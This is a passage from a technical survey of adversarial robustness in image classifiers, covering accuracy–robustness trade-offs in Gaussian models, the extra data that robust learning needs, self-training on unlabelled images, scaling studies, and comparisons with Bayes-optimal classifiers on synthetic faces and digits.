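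Tanner and colleagues find the same kind of trade-off in a model with two blocks of features that are equally useful but not equally robust. Protecting the non-robust block more strongly during training raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The total robust error falls if the attacker's budget is small enough. Protecting all features equally also works well, because training then reduces the weights on the non-robust features first. The same two defences, equal protection and extra protection for low-variance directions, were effective on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

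The trade-off depends on how the attacked directions relate to θ₀. If the attack is strongest in directions perpendicular to θ₀, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error, so the robust error equals the clean error. Training then removes only weights that don't help classification, such as the accidental weight on the useless third coordinate in the tilted-boundary example. Removing that weight makes the rule both more accurate and more robust. If the attack is strongest along θ₀, the attacker exploits weights that are necessary for classification. There is then a single best training budget, and a larger one increases the robust error.

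Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, isolate the perturbations that leave the true score unchanged, which they call consistent attacks. For an ℓ2 attacker and unit noise in every direction, the share of inputs open to such an attack is

2Φ(ε sin θ) − 1,

where θ is the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. Suppose θ is 18 degrees, which means a clean error of 10% without label noise. In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has length 100, yet a consistent attack of length 5 can flip the prediction on 88% of inputs. Reducing θ lowers both the clean error and this vulnerability, and at θ = 0 consistent attacks no longer exist. There is no trade-off between clean accuracy and resistance to consistent attacks in this case. If images are similar, adversarial training could improve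 robustness to perturbations that people ignore without giving up useful features, provided it learns the right direction from limited data.

Structure in the data can also weaken the trade-off. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies models, including a Gaussian mixture, that generate high-dimensional inputs from a few underlying variables. As the number of input coordinates grows relative to the number of underlying variables, classifiers can become both robust and accurate. In the paper's experiments, the trade-off weakened even when the training method did not use this structure.

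Requiring less than worst-case robustness has a similar effect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers probabilistic robustness, which tolerates failures on a small share of the possible perturbations, in a Gaussian regression problem. For any positive share, the gap between probabilistically robust and clean performance vanishes as the dimension grows, while under worst-case robustness the gap remains in every dimension.

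## How much training data robustness needs

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks generalise poorly, perhaps because 50,000 images are enough to learn an accurate classifier but too few to learn a robust one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove that learning a robust classifier in the two-Gaussian model takes more data than learning an accurate one.

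### One example or √d examples

Schmidt and colleagues assume independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates and a mean vector μ of length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about 1 or −1. The learned weights are the average of label times input over the n training examples. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single training example is enough to reach 99% clean accuracy with high probability.

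Robust accuracy takes more. For an ℓ∞ budget ε of up to 1/4 and noise of at most d^(1/4)/32, they prove that 64ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. (For budgets below ¼d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.) They also prove a lower bound that applies to every learning method. If the coordinates of μ come from a standard Gaussian distribution, no method can guarantee an expected robust accuracy noticeably above 50% as long as

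n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d).

A classifier that always gives the same answer is already right 50% of the time. With σ proportional to d^(1/4) and a fixed perturbation budget, the lower bound grows like √d/log d. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

These theorems describe growth with dimension and give little guidance for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. For d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, the first theorem gives a figure of 222 examples, while the lower bound is less than one example and so rules out nothing. With noise of d^(1/4)/32, the lower bound reaches one example only when d exceeds ten trillion.

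### Where the estimation error goes

An exact calculation for d = 3,072 shows why robustness takes more data. Suppose every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1, and σ is 4.83, the noise level at which one example gives 99% clean accuracy. After training on one example, each weight equals its true value plus an error with standard deviation 4.83, so 42% of the weights have the wrong sign.

These errors mostly cancel on clean inputs. The score of a class +1 input has a mean of about 3,072, which the errors in the weights typically change by only 268. The errors also raise the score's standard deviation to about 1,320, but the mean is still 2.33 standard deviations above zero.

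An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the errors do not cancel. The absolute weights average 3.94, and the attack removes about 3,023 of the 3,072. If the learner knew μ exactly, they would average 1 and the same attack would remove only 768.

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 99.0% | 51% |
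| 2 | 2.8 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.9 | practically 100% | 99.4% |
| Unlimited | 1 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Five examples are far fewer than the 222 in the theorem, but the gap between what clean and robust accuracy require widens with dimension. Suppose σ grows with d so that one example always gives 99% clean accuracy. For inputs with 150,528 coordinates, the size of an ImageNet image, the averaging learner needs 7 examples to get above 50% robust accuracy and 14 to reach 99%. For 100 million coordinates, it needs about 180 and 210 examples, respectively.

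### Why a cleverer learner does not help

The proof of the lower bound uses the distribution of μ given the training data. The best estimate of μ is the average of label times input, multiplied by n/(n + σ²), which shrinks it towards zero. Given the data, a new input follows a Gaussian distribution centred on this estimate if its class is +1 and on minus the estimate if its class is −1, with the same covariance in both cases.

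An attacker who has the training data can subtract the guess from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no rule learned from those data can tell them apart. The attack stays within the budget if no coordinate of the guess is larger than ε, which is likely when examples are few and noise is high. Because the perturbation depends on the data and not on the classifier, it works against every classifier trained on those data. The model thus gives a second reason why attacks transfer between classifiers, besides the classifiers' similar weights.

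A learner that knows more about the problem can achieve robustness with fewer examples than the bound requires. Schmidt and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class only slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need one example for clean accuracy and, up to a logarithmic factor, about √d for robustness. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1, the rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough for both.

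MNIST is close to this example, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness there. On CIFAR-10 the same layer made no significant difference. Networks trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) always needed more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 images, accuracy without an attack levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

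### A signal-to-noise ratio under attack

Schmidt and colleagues keep the data fixed and add an attacker, which makes the classification task itself harder. Dan and colleagues separate this effect from the difficulty of learning. They define a signal-to-noise ratio under attack,

r = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)),

where z is the perturbation within the budget that makes the remaining signal μ − z as small as possible relative to the noise. The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). In the ten-thousand-coordinate example, r is 6 without an attacker and falls to 2 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, because each coordinate's mean falls from 0.03 to 0.01.

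They prove that the best learner's extra robust error, beyond this minimum, is roughly proportional to

e^(−r²/8) · d/n.

The upper and lower bounds match up to lower-order terms in r, for any covariance and a wide range of norms. The same formula holds for ordinary learning, with the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio in place of r. Learning a robust classifier is therefore about as hard as learning an ordinary one for a noisier problem, and the attacker raises the data requirement only by lowering r.

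The gap between robust and standard learning depends on the budget and the signal, so no single factor such as √d describes it. With unit noise and an ℓ2 budget ε, robustness multiplies the extra error at a given n by about exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2). (The paper's general formula for this ratio has its sign reversed.) For ‖μ‖ = 3, the factor is 2.4 at a budget of 0.3 and 12 at a budget of 1. For ‖μ‖ = 10 and a budget of 5, it is about 10¹⁶, mainly because the clean error is so close to zero; even the best robust error is below one in a million.

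The d/n rate and the √d result are compatible because they concern different amounts of data. When the noise is low, about √d examples are enough to get from guessing to high accuracy. The d/n rate describes how fast the remaining error shrinks toward zero once n is large compared with d. The learner that achieves this rate has to estimate the whole covariance matrix.

Dan and colleagues also show that simple averaging can fall short of the best robust error even with unlimited data. In one of their 50-dimensional simulations, the first coordinate has mean 1.1, the others have mean 0.1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The attacker can erase the signal in the other 49 coordinates, so the best robust rule uses only the first and has a robust error of 15.9%. Averaging unlimited data recovers the mean vector μ exactly, but using μ as the weights gives a robust error of 19.9%.

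### Why the extra examples need no labels

Robustness requires predictions to stay the same near natural inputs, and a learner can improve this stability without knowing the correct labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, unlabelled inputs can close the gap between the amount of labelled data needed for standard and robust learning. The method is self-training, in which a first classifier labels new inputs and a second one learns from those labels.

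A direct calculation illustrates the steps for d = 3,072, with means again of 1 or −1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4, and the noise raised to σ = 11.3.

1. One labelled example gives a rough classifier with about 67% clean accuracy and 29% robust accuracy.
2. The rough classifier labels 1,000 new inputs and gets about a third of them wrong.
3. The second learner averages label times input. Correct labels contribute μ and wrong ones −μ, which leaves (2/3 − 1/3)μ = μ/3.
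4. Averaging also reduces the noise in each coordinate to 11.3/√1,000 = 0.36, about the same size as the remaining signal of 0.33. After one example, the noise was eleven times the signal.

The second classifier has a robust accuracy of about 99%. Some of the first classifier's error remains after averaging, because its labels depend partly on the noise in the inputs, but this effect is small here. Reaching the same robust accuracy with correct labels would take about 110 examples. Self-training needs about nine times as many inputs because two thirds of the signal cancels, but it needs only one label.

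Carmon and colleagues show that self-training needs only a constant factor more inputs than learning with correct labels, provided there are enough labelled examples to reach a clean error of one third. If half of the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant and contain no signal, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs, or four times as many inputs in total.

### Half a million unlabelled images

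To test this on networks, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They labelled these images with an ordinary network, then used TRADES to train a second network on them and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, original images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
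| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Standard training, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0% |

With a different training method that allows provable guarantees, the unlabelled images also raised guaranteed accuracy, from 58.6% to 63.8% at a budget of 2/255. The gain of seven points is therefore not just a result of attacks failing to find errors.

The last row contradicts the equal-noise model, in which ordinary averaging becomes robust once it has enough data. The tilted boundary could explain this, because when the noise is unequal, ordinary training can learn a fragile rule even with unlimited data. For these networks, the extra images improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

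The prediction that labels matter little holds up better. On SVHN, with a budget of 4/255, training on 73,000 labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 more images raised it to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images beat training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) independently found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

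Carmon and colleagues selected the 500,000 images that a classifier trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes rated as the best matches, but robustness still improved when random images made up half of the unlabelled set. Stronger augmentation of the original images gave essentially no gain in robustness, which suggests that the network needed new images and not just more variation in the old ones.

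### Generated images and larger networks

Researchers have since replaced collected images with generated ones, mostly from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71%. It also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than standard training, and that some of the best results are hard to reproduce exactly.

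Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy by training on 300 million generated images. The RobustBench record has barely improved since.

To find out what limits robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the loss with the formula

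L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and E the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the images. With good images, the most efficient use of ten times the computation is to make the network about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the poorest images, the factors are about 5.4 and 1.9, since more images of low quality are worth less.

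Other studies also found that data alone has diminishing returns. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* examines 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does. Each doubling of the data helped these networks less than the last, and the gains from generated images eventually faded unless the network grew too. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) varied the number of generated images from zero to 50 million and found that more images still helped, but that also using the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal helped more.

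Larger networks also seem more robust to milder disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The tests used random perturbations, masks and altered images, so they provide little evidence about robustness to worst-case attacks.

### Does the measured rate match the Gaussian one?

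Robust accuracy in networks improves much more slowly with added data than the d/n rate implies. On CIFAR-10, the 500,000 unlabelled images made the training set eleven times as large, so the d/n rate predicts that the extra error, meaning the shortfall from the best possible robust accuracy, should fall to an eleventh. If the best possible accuracy is 90%, as the fitted formula suggests, the extra error fell from 34.6 to 27.5 percentage points, not to the predicted 3 or so. It therefore fell roughly as n^(−0.1). On SVHN, 8.3 times as many labelled images reduced the robust error from 24.7% to 13.6%, which is roughly n^(−0.3) if perfect robustness is possible.

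These estimates are rough because each uses only two points and the added images differ from the original ones. But the discrepancy is large enough that only the direction of the Gaussian prediction holds for deep networks. One likely reason is that a linear rule has only d weights to learn, while a deep network must also learn its features.

These experiments do not really test the √d prediction, which concerns what happens as the number of coordinates grows. They varied the number of images but not their size. A direct test would train networks on the same images at several resolutions and compare how many images they need at each resolution for clean and for robust accuracy.

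### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network. They showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool that network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%. Roughly one in ten attacked images no longer fits its original label.

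The low-noise model of Schmidt and colleagues has no such ceiling. Its classes remain far apart after the attack, so enough data brings robust accuracy close to 100%. The more general model of Dan and colleagues allows a ceiling at any level. A ceiling of 90% corresponds to r = 2.56, but nobody can calculate r for photographs, so the model could not have predicted that figure. The model has a similar source of error, because its attacks can also make the other class more probable.

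The figure of 90% is uncertain. The fitted formula is extrapolated over nearly nine orders of magnitude in computation, and the human study was small. The study's images also came from an attack on a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such images fool people more easily than images from attacks on ordinary networks. Still, the study weakens the assumption that people can always recognise an image after a change of 8/255 per pixel. If the estimate is right, invalid images account for about 10 of the 26 percentage points that the best network still loses under attack, and the other 16 are errors that people would not make.

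## Training against perturbations larger than the class separation

Adversarial training normally uses perturbation budgets small enough that the perturbed inputs still carry some information about their class. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) tests budgets far above that limit. A linear classifier trained on Gaussian data could still reach almost the best possible clean accuracy, while a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 learned nothing. Hayes presents this contrast as a warning against drawing conclusions about deep networks from Gaussian models, but much of the contrast comes from how the linear classifier was trained rather than from the Gaussian data.

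### Why the weights are mostly positive

Hayes uses the two-Gaussian model with equal noise and a positive mean μⱼ in every coordinate. The loss is linear, which means it is simply minus the label times the score, −y(w·x). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε raises it by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A training step with learning rate η therefore changes each weight by

η(y xⱼ − ε·sign(wⱼ)).

The average of y xⱼ is μⱼ, so a positive weight changes by η(μⱼ − ε) on average and a negative one by η(μⱼ + ε). If ε is smaller than μⱼ, both changes are positive, so the weight grows without limit. If ε is larger, the weight falls when it is positive and rises when it is negative, so it oscillates around zero.

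In Hayes's example, μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = ½. A positive weight falls by 0.25 at each step, and a negative one rises by 1.25. Starting from a tiny positive value r, the weight goes through

r → r − 0.25 → r + 1 → r + 0.75 → r + 0.5 → r + 0.25 → r.

The weight is positive at five of every six steps. With one coordinate, only its sign matters, so training that stops at a random step produces the optimal classifier five times out of six.

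The steps are unequal because the attacker always works against the current classifier. When the weight is positive, the attacker pushes inputs of class +1 down by 1.5, which outweighs the signal of 1. When the weight is negative, it pushes them up, which adds to the signal.

A short calculation gives the long-run share p of steps at which the weight is positive. Because the weight stays near zero, its average change must be zero, so p(μ − ε) + (1 − p)(μ + ε) = 0 and

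p = ½ + μ/(2ε).

This holds for any constant learning rate, with or without noise in the inputs. Hayes is right that a positive weight is more likely at every budget, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, and p is only 52.5% at ε = 20μ.

### One coordinate and one hundred

Hayes first trained a one-coordinate classifier for 100,000 steps, with μ and the noise both set to 1. The weight was positive more often than negative at perturbation budgets (ε) up to 20. Test accuracy was 84.12% at ε = 0 and 84.06% at ε = 20; the maximum possible is 84.13%.

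This agreement is weak evidence because a classifier with one weight and no intercept can have only two accuracies, 84.13% if the weight is positive and 15.87% if it is negative. The result at ε = 20 must come from a step at which the weight was positive. Averaged over all steps, the accuracy would be about 52%.

The second experiment had 100 coordinates with the same mean and noise, so the best classifier is practically perfect. At perturbation budgets of 1.5μ, 2μ and 4μ, training with the linear, cross-entropy or hinge loss reached perfect test accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. At 10μ, accuracy averaged 80–90% with the linear and cross-entropy losses but swung between 0% and 100% with the hinge loss.

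The extra coordinates help because their errors partly cancel. Without noise, each weight is uniformly distributed over time between η(μ − ε) and η(μ + ε), so its average is ημ. This fits Hayes's observation that the average weight oscillated around η with the linear and hinge losses. The table gives direct calculations for the linear loss, assuming the weights oscillate independently.

| Budget | Steps with a positive weight | Average accuracy, 1 coordinate | Average accuracy, 100 coordinates |
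|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5μ | 83% | 73% | practically 100% |
| 4μ | 62.5% | 59% | over 99% |
| 10μ | 55% | 53% | 89% |
| 20μ | 52.5% | 52% | 73% |

The calculation reproduces the 80–90% figure at 10μ. With the hinge loss, the swings suggest that the weights changed sign together, which would prevent the errors from cancelling.

None of these classifiers is robust at its training budget, and Hayes does not claim that they are. With 100 coordinates and a budget of 1.5μ, even the best classifier for clean data has a robust accuracy of almost zero, compared with 50% for a classifier that always predicts the same class.

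### The loss is lowest at zero

The robust loss averaged over the data is the sum of ε|wⱼ| − μⱼwⱼ over all coordinates. If ε is larger than every μⱼ, any nonzero weight raises this sum, so the minimum is at w = 0, where the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. The accuracy in Hayes's experiments therefore comes entirely from steps that overshoot the minimum.

Hayes's update pushes a weight away from the minimum at zero. It sets sign(0) to 0, so a weight of exactly zero increases by ημ on average. A proximal method would keep that weight at zero when using the average gradient, because it takes a gradient step on the clean loss and then moves each weight towards zero by up to ηε without crossing it. At these budgets, the cross-entropy and hinge losses also have their minimum at zero, so switching to either does not remove the problem.

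In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu et al. (2020) prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. They show that zero weights minimise the robust loss above some perturbation size, and conclude that training then fails completely and produces a constant classifier. Hayes found perfect clean accuracy in what seems to be the same situation. The two results are compatible because Liu et al. describe the minimum of the loss, while Hayes describes the training steps around it.

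Large step sizes can also affect adversarial training at smaller budgets. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) assume that a linear classifier can separate the training data even under attack. They show that the loss in adversarial logistic regression can still rise occasionally, no matter how long training lasts, but that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin under attack for any constant learning rate. This convergence result doesn't cover Hayes's budgets, where no linear classifier can separate the data under attack.

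Hayes also claims that any vector of positive weights is Bayes-optimal. This is true with one coordinate, but with more than one and equal noise in each, the weight vector w must be parallel to μ. If μ = (1, 1) and the noise has standard deviation 1, the weights (1, 1) give an error of 7.9% and the weights (10, 1) give 13.7%. The mistake hardly affects the 100-coordinate experiment, where the signal is so strong that many weight vectors classify almost perfectly.

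Hayes points out in an appendix that the linear loss has another weakness: it cannot learn an intercept, the constant that shifts the boundary away from zero. The gradient for the intercept is minus the label, which averages to zero when the classes are balanced. If the class means are 3 and 1, with unit noise, the best boundary is at 2 and gives 84% accuracy, but training with the linear loss moves the boundary towards 0, where accuracy is about 58%. The hinge loss does not have this problem.

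### What the CIFAR-10 comparison can show

Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD attacks with budgets of 32/255, 127/255 and 255/255. At the two larger budgets, test accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

The minimum of the Gaussian model's loss predicts this failure. With a budget of 127/255, an attacker can turn every image almost the same uniform grey, so the network has almost nothing to learn from. It does best by giving every image the same prediction, which is equivalent to zero weights in the Gaussian model. The oscillation that made the linear classifier accurate does not carry over to the network.

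The comparison can't show why it fails to carry over, because the two experiments differ in the data, the model, the loss and the number of classes. The learning rate differs too, since Hayes kept it constant for the linear classifier and reduced it twice for the ResNet. The budgets are also hard to compare, because Hayes doesn't measure the difference between class means on CIFAR-10. Four control experiments would help to separate these explanations:

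- Train the ResNet-18 on Gaussian data at budgets of 1.5μ to 10μ. If it fails there too, the images are not the cause.
- Train a linear classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes, with budgets set relative to the difference between their means.
- Train the ResNet-18 on the same two classes, to test the effect of having ten.
- Train the linear classifier on Gaussian data with a proximal method, which should remove most of the accuracy if overshooting is the cause.

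Hayes ran none of these, and nobody seems to have run the full set. Liu and colleagues provide partial evidence on networks. Their theorem does not cover deep networks, but they also trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and found that larger perturbation budgets made it harder for training to escape the region around the initial weights. Some runs ended with a constant classifier.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that the training loss did not fall at large budgets on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. Training succeeded on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 32/255 when it started from the weights of a network trained at 8/255, and on MNIST at 0.4 when it started from a network trained at 0.3. Some failures at large budgets therefore come from the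 starting point, not from the lack of a robust solution. The starting point probably doesn't explain Hayes's result at 127/255, where the attack removes nearly all the information.

### When more training data hurts

Two papers use the linear loss to predict that more data can make adversarially trained classifiers worse on clean inputs, which is a separate question from how much data robust accuracy requires. Both papers use the two-Gaussian model with independent noise and limit every weight to between −W and W, because the linear loss would otherwise let some weights grow without bound.

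*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the gap in clean test loss between adversarial and standard training. When every coordinate has the same mean μ, adding training data first widens the gap and then closes it if the perturbation budget is below μ, but keeps widening it if the budget is above μ.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study how the clean test loss changes as training data is added. When the attacker is weak, more data always lowers the loss. When the perturbation budget is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. When the budget is μ or more, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

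Both results rely on a formula for the trained weights that appears to be wrong. Let uⱼ be the average of label times input in coordinate j. Training should choose wⱼ to maximise uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|. If |uⱼ| > ε, the best choice is the largest allowed weight with the sign of uⱼ. If |uⱼ| < ε, the best choice is zero, but the formula gives the largest allowed weight with the opposite sign, which is the worst possible choice.

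The table gives recalculated results for the one-coordinate example of Min and colleagues, with μ = 1, noise of standard deviation 2 and W = 1. A test loss of −1 means the weight always has the right sign and full size, 0 is the loss of a zero weight, and 1 means the weight always has the wrong sign.

| Training examples | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 0.9, true minimum | ε = 1.5, published formula | ε = 1.5, true minimum |
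|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.34 | −0.51 | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −0.89 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the true minimum, the double descent disappears and more data always helps at budgets below μ. Above μ, more data still hurts eventually, but only because training more reliably produces a model that ignores the coordinate. The correction halves the gap that Chen and colleagues found but doesn't change its shape.

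Min and colleagues also report results without the linear loss. In one, a single-threshold classifier is trained to minimise the number of errors under attack, with μ and the noise both equal to 1. As the amount of training data increased, the clean error rose when the budget exceeded μ, and rose and then fell at budgets between 0.7 and 1.0. So non-monotone behaviour can occur without the faulty formula. Above μ, the reason for the rise is again that the best robust rule is constant. The attack swaps the order of the two classes, so a threshold that must call high values positive does best by moving far from both classes.

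For a support vector machine trained on Gaussian data with mean (1, 1) and unit noise, more training data began to raise the clean test loss at a perturbation size somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, which is below the signal of 1 in each coordinate. This result is harder to dismiss, though it is for the hinge loss and not the error rate.

In linear regression, the perturbation budget at which more training data begins to hurt depends heavily on the input distribution. Min and colleagues found that this threshold was between 0.6 and 0.8 for Gaussian inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs from a Poisson distribution shifted up by 1, with mean 6.

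Neither paper tests a neural network. At ordinary perturbation sizes, the evidence from networks is mixed. Extra unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the opposite of what one would expect from the strong-attacker case. On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when there were few training images, which resembles the widening gap that Chen and colleagues describe.

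*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* compares adversarial training with standard training on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. Adversarial training had a higher robust error than standard training when there were few examples, but a lower one when there were enough. These results are for robust error, while Chen and colleagues and Min and colleagues make predictions about clean inputs.

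## Neural networks trained on Gaussian data

Hayes's comparison changed the data and the learner together. Training a neural network on Gaussian data makes it possible to separate their effects, because one can calculate the best possible classifier and how far its boundary lies from the data. If the trained network is easier to fool than that classifier, the extra vulnerability must come from the learner.

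Richardson and Weiss (2020) used this design in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. In a simple case, they took two pictures of faces as the class means and added independent noise to each of the 49,152 pixel values. The best boundary is flat and lies halfway between the two faces, so fooling the best classifier takes a large, visible change. Much smaller changes fooled a convolutional network trained on these images.

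### When the best classifier is robust

To make more realistic data, Richardson and Weiss modelled each class as a mixture of many Gaussians. Each Gaussian varies widely in a few directions and has only slight noise in the others, so it covers a thin, flat patch of the image space. Many such patches together can follow a curved surface. They fitted one mixture to each of two classes of real images and drew new training and test images from the mixtures. Since they knew both densities, they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier by checking which density was higher at each image.

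They proved that the optimal classifier is robust if all the Gaussians have the same variances along their own few directions and the same noise σ in all others. As σ tends to zero, the optimal rule chooses the class whose patch, extended to a full flat subspace, is nearest. If subspaces of different classes are at least D apart, then no perturbation shorter than D/2 changes the prediction, as in Yang and colleagues' theorem for well-separated classes. The dimension of the images does not appear in this result.

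Symmetry alone does not ensure much robustness, because D, the distance between the subspaces, can be tiny. The two-coordinate example of a tilted boundary meets the condition, but its subspaces are parallel lines only 0.04 apart, so the guarantee covers only perturbations up to about 0.02.

Even the optimal classifier can be fragile when the classes are not symmetric. Suppose both classes have mean 0 in a single coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class +1 and 1 in class −1. The two densities are equal at about ±0.03, so the optimal rule predicts class +1 between those points. Its clean error is 1.3%, but nearly every input of class +1 lies within a few hundredths of the boundary. The two-Gaussian model excludes this case because its classes share one covariance.

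Richardson and Weiss tested both cases on their synthetic images. In the symmetric version, they set σ to 0.01 for every Gaussian. In the asymmetric version, they added one outlier Gaussian to each class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. For male and female faces, the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For the digits 0 and 6, the average was 3.0 in the symmetric version and 0.5 in the asymmetric one. On the faces, changes shorter than 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of length 3 were easy to see.

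### Fifteen datasets with a known optimum

Richardson and Weiss then trained several kinds of classifier on 15 symmetric datasets. Twelve came from CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling, and three from pairs of MNIST digits. The table gives the average length of a successful attack for five of them.

| Dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
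|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks had at least 98% clean accuracy on all 15 datasets, but on the three face datasets in the table, attacks could fool them with perturbations only about a quarter as long as the optimal classifier would require. On the two datasets of digits, the perturbations were 60–70% as long. Making the networks wider or deeper, or training them on up to a million images, did not make them more robust. A shortage of data, the explanation suggested by the model of Schmidt and colleagues, therefore seems unlikely to be the cause here. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network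 was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

An RBF support vector machine (SVM) scores an image by summing contributions from training images, and each contribution shrinks with distance. It came much closer to the optimum on the same data, so robust learning from these samples was possible. The linear SVM was the most fragile of the classifiers, although it is also trained to have a wide margin. Richardson and Weiss attribute this to its inability to match the optimal boundary, which is curved.

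The linear SVM classified every dataset with 100% accuracy, yet an average perturbation of about 0.5 reversed its predictions on the faces. Its score is therefore a useful non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The symmetric data contain such features, and training favours them even though a classifier can reach 100% accuracy without them.

The RBF SVM's good results should be treated with some caution. Richardson and Weiss chose the narrowest width of the contributions that still gave high accuracy, a choice that favours robustness, and the SVM's clean accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%. Their attack also failed on some images. On the eyeglasses data, the SVM classified 22% of images correctly even after an attack with no limit on length, which should always succeed because it could turn any image into one of the other class. The averages leave out these failures, so the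 true distances could be longer or shorter than those in the table. Where Richardson and Weiss repeated the test with a stronger attack, the distances were similar.

### How realistic are the images?

The synthetic faces are varied but blurred. Networks trained on them were about five percentage points less accurate on real CelebA images than networks trained on real images. For example, they were 88.0% accurate at telling men from women, compared with 92.3%. This loss is fairly small, so the synthetic images capture much of what matters for classification.

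A more serious objection is that the synthetic classes are too easy to separate. The optimal classifier is close to 100% accurate on all 15 datasets, while networks trained and tested on real images of five of the attributes were 86% to 98% accurate. Richardson and Weiss also imposed the symmetry by giving every Gaussian the same small noise. If real images are asymmetric, part of a network's vulnerability on photographs could be necessary for optimal clean accuracy.

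They therefore repeated the comparison on real CelebA images and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The RBF SVM was again the most robust of the trained classifiers and the linear SVM the least. But on CIFAR-10, the RBF SVM's clean accuracy was on average 7% lower than the convolutional network's, so we can't tell how much of its robustness was due to a tradeoff with accuracy. The synthetic datasets remain the better evidence that training can cause vulnerability, because the optimal classifier is known only for them.

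### Gradient training on clusters

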